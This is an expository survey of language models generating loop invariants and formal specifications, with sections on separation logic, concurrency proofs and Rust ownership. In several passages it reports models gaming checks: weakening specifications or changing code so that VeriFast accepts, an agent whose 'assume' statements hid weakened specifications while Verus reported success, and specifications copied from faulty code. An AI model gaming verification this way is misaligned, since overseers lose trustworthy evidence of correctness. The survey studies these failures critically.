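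Bharti and colleagues raised the number of programs solved to 133 out of 133 with a simpler design. They used the solver Z3 and three of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The prompt contained the program and a template of the obligations. They added any counterexample or syntax error from Z3 to the next prompt and allowed at most five attempts per program. The model o1 solved every program at the first attempt. The smaller o3-mini solved 95 at the first attempt and the rest within four attempts, whereas Lemur with GPT-4 had averaged 4.7 attempts on the programs it solved. They attribute most of the gain to the better models rather than to the verifier.

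To check a candidate loop invariant, a solver should look for a state that violates any one of the proof obligations. Violating preservation requires the loop test to be true, and violating exit requires it to be false, so no state can violate both. If the solver had to violate every obligation in the same state, it would always fail, and the tool would accept any candidate. Bharti and colleagues print the three formulas before a single solver call, which would have this effect. Their tool must have made separate calls, however, because they report a counterexample to the exit obligation that a joint call could never return.

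Slightly older models did much worse. *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin, 2025) tested models from 2024 on 210 problems, with 50 guesses at each. GPT-4o solved 40% when given only the problem, 49% with instructions on how to find an invariant, and 76% when the prompt included two similar problems with their solutions. Instructions and examples together gave the highest figure, 78%, but that excludes the more than half of prompts that were too long for the model.

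Akhond and colleagues also asked for invariants that had to meet only one obligation. GPT-4o succeeded on 45% of problems for establishment, 40% for exit and 15% for preservation. These rates are surprisingly low, because each obligation is trivial to meet on its own. The statement "true" meets establishment and preservation for any loop, and "false" meets preservation and exit. The model's answers were presumably still attempts at a useful invariant, and such attempts most often fail preservation.

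Feedback helped these models very little. GPT-4o repaired 6% of its wrong invariants when given the error message and 16% when also given the values that caused the failure. In one case the invariant failed for n = −1. The model patched the invariant to handle that value, but the new version failed for n = −2. The model patched that too, and eventually returned to its first guess. A counterexample identifies a single bad state, and the model excluded each one as a special case instead of inferring that the invariant lacked some general fact.

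### Does the guess help a verifier?

Older tools can already verify many of these test programs, so Wei and colleagues measured how much a model's guess adds to a verifier that can find invariants by itself. Their system, Quokka, prompts the model for a single invariant at the head of one loop. The verifier then checks in parallel whether the invariant always holds and whether the program's final assertion follows if the invariant is assumed. The proof succeeds only if both checks do. In their example, the final assertion is x ≠ 700. The invariant x > 0 is correct but doesn't help prove the assertion, whereas "x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7" is enough to prove it, since 700 is a multiple of 7.

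Quokka's evaluation covered nine models on 866 C programs from SV-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools, with the established tool UAutomizer as the verifier. GPT-5.2 did best, with 710 verified invariants. With a limit of 60 seconds per program, its guessed invariants let UAutomizer solve 21 programs that it could not solve alone in that time. With a limit of 500 seconds, they added only one. Taking the best of eight guesses raised these numbers to 25 and 3. On this set, the guesses mostly saved time. They helped more on a collection of programs from the Lemur project that UAutomizer could not solve in ten minutes. Quokka solved 24 of those within 500 seconds, and Lemur, upgraded to the same model, solved 20.

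Wei and colleagues read 50 guesses on which the verifier had timed out. Only 7 were wrong. In 19 cases the model had repeated the assertion it was supposed to help prove, and 4 more guesses were nearly the same as the assertion. Another 9 were trivial, such as a simple bound on a variable. In 6 cases the program's own assertion was false, and the remaining 5 were strong invariants that were still too hard for the verifier. The usual failure is therefore a true statement that doesn't help the proof, such as r ≥ 0 for DIV.

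### Checking the model's reasoning

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, tried to give the model better feedback than a counterexample. One of their examples is a loop that moves a up or down by 1 on each of m passes, where m > 0:

```
a := 0; j := 1;
while j ≤ m do
    either a := a + 1 or a := a − 1;
    j := j + 1
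```

The program should end with −m ≤ a ≤ m. GPT-4o proposed the invariants −(j − 1) ≤ a ≤ j − 1, j ≥ 1 and m > 0. These are inductive, but the exit obligation fails because they allow j to be far larger than m when the loop ends. When Li and colleagues told the model only that its invariants were too weak, it replaced the bound on a with −m ≤ a ≤ m. That bound is not inductive, because an iteration that starts with a equal to m can break it.

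The LORIS tool instead asks the model to write a proof of the failed obligation in ordinary language. A separate session turns each step into a logical implication, and a solver checks the implications one by one. Here the model had inferred j = m + 1 from j > m at the end. The solver rejected that step, LORIS reported the failure to the model, and the model added the missing bound, j ≤ m + 1.

With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 single-loop C programs in at least one of five runs, and 93.1% of all 2,300 runs succeeded. Two rival systems, LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv, solved 414 and 409 programs with the same model. The model never solved 140 of the 445 at its first attempt and needed the feedback for them. Li and colleagues manually checked 108 steps that had been translated into logic and found 90 (83.3%) correct. A bad translation can mislead the model, but it cannot let a false invariant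 through, because Frama-C, a verifier for C, does the final check.

Checking single steps does not help when the model has misunderstood the whole program. One of the unsolved programs contains a branch that flips the sign of y, and the proof depends on noticing that this branch never runs. GPT-4.1 assumed that y could become negative, and it kept refining its account of negative y after the feedback.

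### Loops that depend on one another

Most of these systems handle one loop at a time. When loops interact, the proof of one may depend on the invariant of another. *InvWeaver* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sorting program that it calls bubble sort, although the program works by insertion. The outer loop's invariant is that the first part of the array is in order. The inner loop takes the next element and swaps it leftwards until it fits. Given 2, 5, 7, 4, it swaps 4 with 7 and then with 5, which produces 2, 4, 5, 7.

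To prove that the outer loop preserves its invariant, the inner loop needs three facts about the element being moved, here the 4. The elements to its left are in order, the elements from it onwards are in order, and nothing to its left is greater than anything to its right. The last fact is needed when the 5 moves to the right of the 4, because the 5 lands just before the 7 and nothing else guarantees that 5 ≤ 7. Wu and colleagues found that earlier tools failed to produce the last two facts. Without them, the verifier reports a failure in the outer loop, although the fix belongs in the inner loop.

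InvWeaver first maps how each loop's obligations depend on other loops. It prompts the model for the outermost invariant first, so that the prompt for an inner loop can include the facts required by the outer loop. When an obligation fails, the tool calculates the weakest precondition that would satisfy it, uses the model to help identify which loop should supply the missing fact, and repeats this if the repair breaks something else. With GPT-5.5, it solved 72 of 82 programs with several loops, while the next best system, AutoSpec, solved 40. On 70 single-loop programs, the scores were 68 and 49. InvWeaver solved 140 programs across both sets, but only 110 when Wu and colleagues turned off the feedback from weakest preconditions.

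Long chains of loops remained difficult for a similar method. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Loop Invariant Generation via Weakest Precondition Reasoning*, King, Koutavas and Kovács (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini work backwards through Java programs and calculate the weakest preconditions itself, before a conventional verifier checked the result. The method succeeded in 99.5% of runs on 150 mostly single-loop programs, but in only 62% of runs on ten harder programs with 2 to 12 loops. Asking the model directly for invariants succeeded in 66.4% and 14% of runs, respectively.

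### Predicting whether a program stops

*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether 2,328 C programs from SV-COMP 2025 terminate, without requiring a full proof. It used the competition's scoring, which rewards caution. A correct "terminates" earns 2 points, and a wrong one loses 32. A correct "does not terminate" earns 1 point, and a wrong one loses 16. To earn that point, the model must also give a valid witness, a graph of program states containing a cycle that the program can follow forever. "Unknown" scores nothing. The researchers took ten answers from each model and counted any disagreement as "unknown". GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have placed them second and third in the competition, behind the specialised tool PROTON.

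A "terminates" verdict in this test comes with no ranking function, so the only evidence for it is the model's past accuracy. The rules did require evidence for non-termination verdicts, but the models often could not provide it. The checking tool accepted a witness for only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct non-termination verdicts, although all of GPT-5's witnesses were in the correct format.

The graph format may account for part of this. On 40 short programs, Sultan and colleagues asked for a formula instead of a graph, describing exactly the inputs on which the program never stops. For DIV with any integers as input, the formula would be y ≤ 0 ∧ x ≥ y. Answering y = 0 ∧ x ≥ 0 would be wrong, because it covers only some of those inputs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the exact formula 87% of the time and a valid graph 80% of the time on the same programs. On 40 programs with products and squares, it gave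 the exact formula about 77% of the time. All the models scored lower on longer programs, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs with several threads.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Wei and colleagues compared the sets of programs on which researchers had tested such systems.

| Test set | Programs | Average lines | Several loops | Arrays or pointers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaM4Inv | 316 | 18 | no | no |
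| Clause2Inv | 366 | 18 | no | no |
| Lemur | 180 | 20 | yes | yes |
| Loopy | 638 | 25 | yes | yes |
| Quokka | 866 | 52 | yes | yes |

Even the longest of these programs are small compared with ordinary software, and most of the invariants concern integers. Bharti and colleagues had Z3 treat the variables in the Code2Inv programs as unbounded integers, so their 133 proofs do not cover overflow in the C code. Wu and colleagues added 85 algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*, which involve arrays, trees and graphs, but they warn that their verifier handles linked data in memory poorly. In all these tests, someone had written the specification beforehand.

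The small programs make it hard to tell whether a model understands a loop or recalls one like it. Akhond and colleagues' best results depended on showing the model similar solved problems, which could be nearly identical to the one being tested. In a pair that they print, the example has the same loop as the problem and a slightly stronger postcondition, so any invariant that solves the example also solves the problem. Wu and colleagues consider leakage a minimal risk because their formal annotations are not public, but *Introduction to Algorithms* states loop invariants for several of its algorithms in plain English.

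Other results are hard to explain as memory of particular programs. Renaming all the variables and functions did not change the models' termination verdicts. King and colleagues included 15 programs with dead code, irrelevant code or misleading names. Only about 4 of their 750 runs failed, so at least about 71 of the 75 runs on those programs succeeded. Models can evidently apply a known pattern to a program that looks different.

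Renaming does not change a loop's structure, however, and the failures suggest that models have more trouble when no familiar pattern fits, as with the branch that could never run. Whether a model recalled an invariant or worked it out does not affect the validity of any single proof, since the verifier checks both in the same way, but it does affect how far these success rates apply to unfamiliar code. A stricter test would change the programs' structure while preserving their meaning, which Sultan and colleagues leave to future work.

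## Pointers, shared memory and concurrency

The substitution rule for assignment can fail in programs that use pointers. A pointer is a variable whose value is the address of a memory cell, and aliasing occurs when two pointers hold the same address. An assignment through one then changes the value read through the other. Threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, cause a similar problem because one thread can change a cell while another is using it. In both cases, a proof has to account for changes that aren't visible in the code being examined.

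### Aliasing and the frame problem

Writing [x] for the contents of the cell at address x, consider two commands:

```
[x] := 3;
[y] := 4
```

The simple assignment rule can fail when two pointers hold the same address. In the program [x] := 3; [y] := 4, the rule finds what must be true before the second command for [x] = 3 to hold at the end by replacing [y] with 4 in "[x] = 3". There is no [y] to replace, so the condition is still [x] = 3, which the first command makes true. The rule therefore seems to prove that the program ends with [x] = 3, but if x and y are the same address, it ends with [x] = 4. The correct condition before the second command is [x] = 3 ∧ x ≠ y.

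One could add such inequalities to every specification, but ten pointers need 45 of them, and a linked list has a pointer in every node. The underlying difficulty is the frame problem, a term from artificial intelligence research. A proof must establish what a command leaves unchanged as well as what it changes, preferably without listing everything unchanged. This is easy for ordinary variables, because a command that never assigns to z cannot affect a fact about z. Reynolds (2002), in *Separation Logic*, calls this principle vital for scaling proofs and shows that it fails for pointers. The command [x] := 4 assigns to no variable, yet it can make "[y] = 3" false.

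### Separation logic

Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed separation logic around 2000 to build the missing inequalities into the assertions. It divides the state into the variables and the heap, the memory the program reaches through pointers. The points-to assertion x ↦ v means that the heap consists of exactly one cell, at address x, containing v. The separating conjunction P ∗ Q means that the heap can be split into two parts that share no cells, with P true of one and Q true of the other.

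The assertion x ↦ 3 ∗ y ↦ 4 implies x ≠ y, and x ↦ 3 ∗ x ↦ 3 is always false, because the two sides of ∗ describe separate parts of the heap and one cell cannot be in both. With an ordinary "and", as in x ↦ 3 ∧ y ↦ 3, both sides describe the same one-cell heap, so x and y must be equal.

The rule for writing to memory mentions only one cell: {x ↦ −} [x] := v {x ↦ v}, where the dash stands for any value. The frame rule extends such small facts to larger heaps:

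if {P} C {Q}, then {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R},

provided that C assigns to no variable in R. Starting from x ↦ − ∗ y ↦ −, the first command of the two-line program gives x ↦ 3 ∗ y ↦ −. The second, with x ↦ 3 as R, gives x ↦ 3 ∗ y ↦ 4.

The frame rule is valid because a triple in separation logic is stronger than an ordinary one. It is false if C ever accesses a cell that P does not cover and that C did not allocate. If the triple holds, C therefore does not access the cells that R describes. Every proof in the logic also rules out accesses to unallocated memory.

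O'Hearn's review article, also called *Separation Logic* (2019), applies the frame rule to a function that deletes a binary tree. The precondition is that the heap consists of the tree, and the postcondition is that the heap is empty, so a function that meets this specification frees every node. The function calls itself on the left subtree, then on the right, and finally frees the root. During the first call, R describes the root and the right subtree. Without the frame rule, the function's specification would also have to state what each call leaves unchanged.

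### Reversing a linked list

Reynolds's main example reverses a linked list without copying it. Each node takes up two adjacent cells, with a value at address i and the address of the next node at i + 1. In the last node, the second cell contains nil instead of an address.

```
j := nil;
while i ≠ nil do
    k := [i + 1];    // remember where the rest of the list starts
    [i + 1] := j;    // link this node to the reversed part
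    j := i;          // the reversed part now starts at this node
    i := k           // move on to the rest
```

Each pass takes the first node off the list at i and puts it at the front of the list at j. For a list containing 1, 2 and 3, the run goes like this:

| Point in the run | List at i | List at j |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 1, 2, 3 | empty |
| After one pass | 2, 3 | 1 |
| After two passes | 3 | 2, 1 |
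| After three passes | empty | 3, 2, 1 |

Let α₀ be the original sequence of values, and let α and β be the sequences now in the lists at i and j. With "list α i" for a heap that consists of such a list, rev for reversal and a dot for joining sequences, the loop invariant is

(list α i ∗ list β j) ∧ rev(α₀) = rev(α)·β.

To prove that a pass through the loop preserves the invariant, we use the loop test, which implies that α is not empty. We call the first value of α a and the rest α′, and we write i ↦ a, k for a node at i that contains a and the address k.

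| Point in the body | The heap |
|---|---|
| After k := [i + 1] | (i ↦ a, k) ∗ list α′ k ∗ list β j |
| After [i + 1] := j | (i ↦ a, j) ∗ list α′ k ∗ list β j |
| The same heap, regrouped | list α′ k ∗ list (a·β) i |
| After j := i and i := k | list α′ i ∗ list (a·β) j |

The write to memory changes only the first part of the heap. The equation about values also still holds, because rev(a·α′)·β equals rev(α′)·a·β. When the loop ends, α is empty, so β is the reverse of α₀. The length of α falls by one on every pass, so the loop terminates.

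Without the separating conjunction, the invariant needs an extra clause to rule out any node reachable from both i and j, because otherwise the write could alter the list at j. If there is a third list the loop should not touch, the invariant needs another clause to keep that list separate from both. In separation logic, the frame rule adds the third list after the proof is finished.

Overlapping structures are harder to verify. Reynolds discusses a tree-copying procedure that also works when two branches share a subtree. The proof for ordinary trees doesn't carry over, because ∗ cannot join descriptions of overlapping branches, so the frame rule cannot be used to show that copying one branch leaves the other intact. Reynolds therefore strengthens the specification to require that any property of the heap true before the copy remains true afterwards.

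### Ownership in Rust

The programming language Rust enforces a kind of separation before the program runs. Every value has one owner. Other code can borrow the value through references, but at any moment either one reference can change it or any number of references can only read it. The compiler rejects code that breaks this rule. In Rust, the two-line program could be a function:

```
fn set(x: &mut i32, y: &mut i32) {
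    *x = 3;
    *y = 4;
}
```

Here x and y are mutable references to 32-bit integers, and *x is the integer that x refers to. The call set(&mut n, &mut n), which passes the same variable twice, does not compile. A verifier can therefore treat *x and *y as two ordinary variables and prove *x = 3 ∧ *y = 4 by simple substitution, with no precondition. For the same function in C, the specification would have to require x ≠ y, and the verifier would have to prove this at every call.

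Rust suits annotation-based verifiers well. Its compiler rules out most aliasing, so few of the formulas that Verus sends to its solver need to describe the heap.

Some Rust code can get around the rule: code marked "unsafe" can use unrestricted pointers, and library types such as Cell and Mutex allow changes through shared references. The RustBelt project proved in Rocq that a model of Rust's type system is safe even with several of these library types, using Iris, a separation logic for concurrent programs. Once such a library has been proved safe, the same reasoning need not be repeated for ordinary code that uses it.

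### Two threads and one counter

Suppose a counter x starts at 0 and two threads each run x := x + 1. The result should be 2, but a processor may carry out each command as a read followed by a write. If both threads read 0 before either writes, both write 1, and x ends at 1. There are six ways to interleave the reads and writes while keeping each thread's own order, and only two end with x = 2. Two threads of ten steps each have 184,756 interleavings, and a third such thread raises the number to more than 5 trillion.

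Owicki and Gries (1976) found a way to avoid enumerating them. One first proves each thread correct as if it ran alone, writing an assertion before every command and one at the end. One then checks that no command in either thread can falsify an assertion in the other's proof. For an assertion A in one proof, and a command T with precondition P in the other, the check is

{A ∧ P} T {A}.

If every check succeeds, the proofs are interference-free, and both postconditions hold once both threads have finished. Two threads of ten assignments each require 220 checks.

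Assume first that each increment of the counter is indivisible. The obvious proof for each thread is {x = 0} x := x + 1 {x = 1}, but it fails the test because the other thread's increment can falsify x = 0. Weakening the precondition to x = 0 ∨ x = 1 does not help, because the other thread might raise x from 1 to 2. No assertions about x alone are enough. Both preconditions must allow x = 0, so the test forces both to allow 1, then 2, and so on without end. The proof also needs a record of which threads have already incremented the counter.

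Owicki and Gries use auxiliary variables, which exist only for the proof, to record which threads have done their increments. Let a and b be auxiliary variables that start at 0. The first thread sets a to 1 in the same indivisible step as its increment, and the second does the same with b.

| Thread | Before its step | After its step |
|---|---|---|
| First | a = 0 ∧ x = a + b | a = 1 ∧ x = a + b |
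| Second | b = 0 ∧ x = a + b | b = 1 ∧ x = a + b |

The second thread's step raises x and b by 1 together and leaves a alone, so it cannot falsify either of the first thread's assertions. Likewise, the first thread's step cannot falsify the second's. At the end a and b are both 1, so x = 2. The program never uses a or b to compute anything else, so deleting them does not affect the result. *Verifying properties of parallel programs* (1976) uses the information in such proofs to show that threads never enter a critical section together or wait for each other forever.

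If the increment is two steps, t := x and then x := t + 1, the first thread's proof requires t = x to hold between them. The other thread's write to x can make that false, so the test fails. This is the correct result, because the program can lose an increment.

With this test, a change to one thread may require new checks against all the others. Concurrent separation logic avoids most of these checks by giving each thread its own part of the heap. If {P₁} C₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} C₂ {Q₂} hold, and neither thread changes variables that the other relies on, then running C₁ and C₂ in parallel takes P₁ ∗ P₂ to Q₁ ∗ Q₂. The proof of O'Hearn's tree-deleting function therefore barely changes when the function deletes both subtrees in parallel. The proof can assign shared cells to a lock. A thread gains ownership of those cells when it acquires the lock and must restore an agreed invariant before releasing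 it.

Safe Rust lets threads change a shared counter only through a lock or an atomic type, whose individual operations are indivisible. The compiler thus rules out unsynchronised access, but a thread that reads an atomic counter in one operation and stores the increased value in another can still overwrite another thread's update.

### Relaxed memory ordering

A proof that covers every interleaving may still not hold on real hardware. Suppose x and y start at 0. One thread runs x := 1 and then r := y, while the other runs y := 1 and then s := x. In every interleaving the last command is a read, and by then both writes have happened, so r or s must be 1. But on x86 processors both can be 0, because each core may hold its write in a buffer while its read goes ahead. Compilers and other processors reorder reads and writes more freely.

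The original interference test assumes that all threads see the same state of a single memory, so a false claim about a program can pass the test when they don't. Programmers can restrict reordering with special instructions, which usually slow the program, but a proof must then show that the program contains enough of these instructions. The survey *Weak Memory Model Formalisms* (2025) cites versions of both the interference test and separation logic for x86 and for C's memory rules. In some of these, assertions describe which writes a particular thread may have seen, so they are considerably more complicated than x = a + b.

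### Language models and the heap

In 2024, most automatic methods for finding loop invariants usually failed on programs with pointers. *Towards General Loop Invariant Generation* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced LIG-MM, a collection of 312 programs that use lists, trees or hash tables. More than half came from university homework and 83 from the Linux kernel and other system software. On the first attempt, GPT-4 found a correct invariant for 12.5% of the programs, and SLING, an older tool that observes programs as they run, found one for 12.8%. AutoSpec, which combines a language model with a verifier and had done well on numerical programs, found none.

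Liu and colleagues' own system solved 38.8%. It ran each loop symbolically for several passes, producing descriptions of one node, then two, then three, and a small language model learned to recognise these chains as parts of a list. The invariants in LIG-MM concern only memory safety and the shape of the data. Liu and colleagues' invariant for list reversal, for example, describes two separate lists but not their values, so a program could put the values in the wrong order and still satisfy it.

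Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, tested models on 303 C functions from 60 programs. VeriFast is a verifier based on separation logic, and it needs many auxiliary annotations. In one example, a function that appends a node to a list has 16 lines of code and 34 lines of these annotations. Many of them "open" a list into its first node and the rest, or "close" the parts into a list again, like the regrouping step in the reversal proof.

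The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Each received every function in three versions: with an English description, with a formal precondition and postcondition, and with a fuller formal specification that also covered details such as integer bounds. The models had one attempt at each version and no feedback from VeriFast. VeriFast accepted 31.4% of the 2,727 answers. The rate rose from 24.6% with English descriptions to 39.9% with the fullest specifications, and it depended heavily on the kind of function.

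| Main difficulty | Functions | Average success | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other heap operations | 85 | 51.2% | 54.1% |
| Recursively defined structures | 134 | 30.9% | 42.0% |
| Concurrency | 45 | 12.3% | 21.5% |
| Loops | 39 | 11.4% | 21.4% |

These figures may slightly overstate success, because they count every answer VeriFast accepted. In 9% of all answers, the model changed the behaviour of the code or introduced a compiler error, and in nearly 8% it weakened the specification or otherwise changed its meaning.

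Fan and colleagues also repaired 354 failed answers by hand and recorded 1,652 errors. Of these, 23% were errors of syntax or type, 71% left out or misplaced something that VeriFast needed, and only 6% were logically wrong or too weak. They conclude that the models mainly lacked knowledge of the verifier rather than general reasoning ability. That seems a little generous, because in more than half of the errors the proof lacked a description of some part of the heap where it was needed. Fan and colleagues note that any verifier based on separation logic would have exposed these errors. One model, for instance, described a list in two adjacent segments but never joined them, so the loop invariant failed. Keeping track of the heap is most of the work in such a proof, though some of it is routine, since an automatic option in VeriFast could fix 39.4% of the errors with "open" and "close".

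### Agents and concurrent proofs

Newer models do much better when they can run the verifier and correct their mistakes. *VerusWeave* (Ribeiro, Afonso et al., 2026) removed parts of the proofs from concurrent Rust code, including a memory allocator and several locks, and asked agents to restore them. In 42 of the 75 smaller tasks, the missing part was ghost code around an atomic operation. Ghost code updates variables that exist only for the proof, like a and b in the counter example. The other 33 tasks required proving that a step of an abstract protocol preserves the protocol's invariants.

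Four agent programs, all using the model GPT-5.6 Luna with 20 minutes per task, each solved between 56 and 64 of the 75 smaller tasks. On 17 larger tasks, which removed all the selected proofs from a module at once, they each solved only 5 to 8. The seven smaller tasks that no agent solved all involved atomic operations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 later solved five of those, but only one of the seven larger tasks that were still unsolved. The original proofs were public, so some of them may have been in the models' training data.

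VerusWeave's rules prohibit the "assume" statement, which makes Verus accept a claim without proof. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026), an agent verified a family of related Rust implementations, and such statements hid weakened specifications while Verus still reported success.

The most complete result is for Iris and RustBelt. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) removed the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules and had Claude Opus 4.7 write new ones. The model proved every lemma, 79% of them at the first attempt, in about 380 hours of model time. Kan and colleagues report that, apart from trivial cases, the new proofs differ from the published ones. The model also proved all 217 lemmas they selected from RustBelt's work on Rust libraries, including those for locks and shared pointers, although some took up to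 13 retries. It also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in the Lean version of Iris, though Rocq proofs of the corresponding results already existed.

Iris proofs can take an expert hours or days each, so this removes a large part of the labour. But Iris and RustBelt had already supplied the definitions and the statement of every lemma. VerusWeave likewise supplies the protocols and their invariants. For a new concurrent program, somebody still has to find an invariant like x = a + b, and neither experiment tested whether a model can do that.

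## Where the specification comes from

In nearly all the experiments described so far, somebody had already specified what the program should do. Most existing software has no formal specification, so an AI system must write one before verifying it. The code alone is not enough, because it shows what the program does, which may differ from what its author wanted.

Suppose a function turns the list 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. It may be a sorting function with a bug that drops repeated items, or a correct function for listing the distinct values in order, and the code would be the same either way. A model that derives the specification from the code will write that the output is strictly increasing and has the same set of values as the input. The function meets this specification, so a verifier will accept the proof even if the programmer wanted an ordinary sort and the dropped items are a bug.

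### The sorting example

Someone specifying a sorting function usually starts by requiring each item in the output to be no greater than the next. A function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because it returns no items that could be out of order, and so does one that always returns 1, 2, 3. Also requiring the output to be as long as the input rules out both functions, but still allows one that returns the right number of zeros.

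*An Exercise in Invariant-based Programming with Interactive and Automatic Theorem Prover Support* (2012) adds the missing condition, that the array must keep all its original values. If "contains the same items" only means that every value in one list occurs in the other, the function that loses repeated items still passes. *Loop invariants* (2012) requires each element to occur the same number of times in both arrays. For a list of integers, only one output then satisfies the specification.

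Similar gaps occur in specifications of production code. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes two theorems about a function in the cryptographic library Plonky3. The function decides how far each round of a protocol should fold its data. The AI prover Aleph proved that the result never exceeds either a configured maximum or the distance left to the target. The protocol needs both facts, but a function that always returned 0 would also satisfy them.

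### Evidence of what the code is for

Documentation and comments are the only common sources that state the code's purpose outright. However, they are often vague or out of date, and when a comment conflicts with the code, the conflict does not show which is wrong.

An existing test records an output that somebody considered right for one input. It can refute a specification, but many specifications are consistent with any finite set of tests. For example, a test that [2, 10, 5, 4] sorts to [2, 4, 5, 10] cannot distinguish an ordinary sort from one that drops repeated items. If a developer copied the expected output from the program, the test may enforce a bug.

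A function's callers show what other code relies on. If one caller runs a binary search on the result, the result must be sorted. If another pairs the result item by item with a second list, the function can't drop any items. But callers may use only part of what the function should guarantee, or rely on behavior that is an accident of the current implementation.

Published standards exist independently of the program, so they don't inherit its bugs. Klaus and colleagues used this kind of source for another part of Plonky3, proving that a folding step in Rust computes the polynomial operation defined in ArkLib, a Lean library of cryptographic protocols. But a standard usually leaves some choices to the implementer, and a program may depart from it on purpose.

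An older implementation can serve as the specification, so nobody has to state the program's purpose. The new program must give the same output as the old one for every input. This suits a rewrite from C into Rust, but it also requires the new program to reproduce the old one's bugs. For example, a replacement for Java's old binary search would have had to fail on the same huge arrays.

Finally, some properties are desirable in almost any program, such as never crashing and never reading outside an array. A model can specify these without any information about the program's purpose. But a program can have all of them and still give the wrong answer, as the function that returns an empty list does.

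### When the code misleads the model

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested what happens when a model sees both the requirement and a program that may be wrong. They used 1,403 short C programs that people had submitted to programming contests, 500 correct and 903 wrong. Each of three models received a problem statement and one program, then wrote a specification for the verifier Frama-C. A faithful specification should make verification fail on a wrong program. Because verification can also fail for other reasons, such as a badly written specification, Wang and colleagues ran each specification on up to 40 contest tests to estimate whether it described the required behaviour.

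The models wrote faithful specifications for only about a quarter of the wrong programs (26.0% for GPT-5.5, 24.6% for GPT-5.4-mini and 24.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro). The figure for GPT-5.5 may be too low, since 303 of its specifications were too complex or otherwise impossible to classify. Frama-C accepted 33 wrong programs under GPT-5.5's specifications. Test runs suggested that the specification followed the faulty code in 27 of these cases and was too weak in the other 6.

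With GPT-5.5's specifications, Frama-C accepted 33 of the 903 wrong programs and only 126 of the 500 correct ones, so about one in five of the programs that passed was wrong. With GPT-5.4-mini's, more than half were wrong, 83 out of 156. These shares depend on the benchmark's ratio of wrong to correct programs, but they show that a successful proof is weak evidence of correctness when the same model wrote the specification with the code in view.

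On the correct programs, 22.7% of the three models' specifications verified when the models were given only the code, compared with 18.5% when they were also given the requirement and 9.3% when they were given the requirement and only the function's signature. But the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean the specifications were better. In one task, the requirement defines a diamond-shaped figure by repeatedly adding cells around the previous one, and the program returns the number of cells as 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 specified that the result is 2n(n − 1) + 1, which Frama-C proved at once. When it also had the requirement, it wrote the step-by-step definition, and the solvers could not find the induction needed to connect that definition to the formula. The first specification just repeats the code. If the program had returned 2n(n + 1) + 1 by mistake, a specification copied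 from it would have verified just as easily.

Repairing specifications after failed proofs has the same weakness, because a proof should fail when the program is wrong. In Wang and colleagues' method, the model first works from the requirement alone, and a second model call can end the repairs even if verification still fails. This raised the average share of faithful specifications for wrong programs from 25.0% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.5, however, the repair rounds slightly reduced the number of these specifications, from 256 to 251.

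### Examples that a specification must accept or reject

One can test a specification much like a program, by giving it inputs and outputs already known to be valid or invalid. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates possible mistakes in a specification with a function that returns the first position of k in a sorted array, counting from 0, or −1 if k is absent.

| Mistake | Faulty condition | Example that exposes it |
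|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strong | The array is strictly increasing | Rejects the valid array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 |
| Precondition too weak | The array has the stated length | Accepts the unsorted array 3, 2, 3 |
| Postcondition too strong | The result is a position containing k | Rejects −1 for k = 24 in the first array |
| Postcondition too weak | The result may be any position containing k | Accepts 3 for k = 20, although the first 20 is at 1 |

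Two of these mistakes are usually easy to notice, because a correct program fails to verify if the precondition is too weak or the postcondition too strong. The other two are more dangerous. If the precondition is too strong, the proof succeeds but leaves out some valid inputs, and if the postcondition is too weak, it succeeds even for some wrong programs. *Spec-Harness* (2026) shows both mistakes in a model's specification, accepted by the verifier OpenJML, for a function that swaps the case of a letter. The specification excludes valid inputs such as "+", and it only requires a lowercase letter to become some capital, so "a" could become "Q".

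Agarwal and colleagues had agents write specifications for 581 problems from the contest site Codeforces, working from the problem statement without seeing a program. Many of the test cases came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had designed to break one another's solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6% if the tests had only included cases that a specification should accept, which means that many of its specifications were too weak to reject incorrect cases.

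Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that had a single correct output for each input and for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a wrong specification. The model could write a correct Python program for 153 of them, so the difficulty was often in the specification rather than the problem.

### Altered programs

Another way to find weak specifications is to introduce a fault into the program and check whether it still verifies. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) does this with hardware designs. If a faulty version passes, the system returns it to the model, which has to strengthen the specification.

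An altered program that passes may also be harmless. Changing > to ≥ in an insertion sort can make it swap equal numbers, but the list still ends up in order. Failure is not conclusive either, because the change may have broken a loop invariant while the postcondition remains too weak to catch the fault. Checking wrong outputs directly against the postcondition is therefore more informative. *SpecRL* (2026) has a model propose plausible wrong outputs, such as numbers that are off by one, and scores a specification by the share it rejects. This needs care when a problem has several right answers, since an altered output may also be correct.

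### Vacuous specifications

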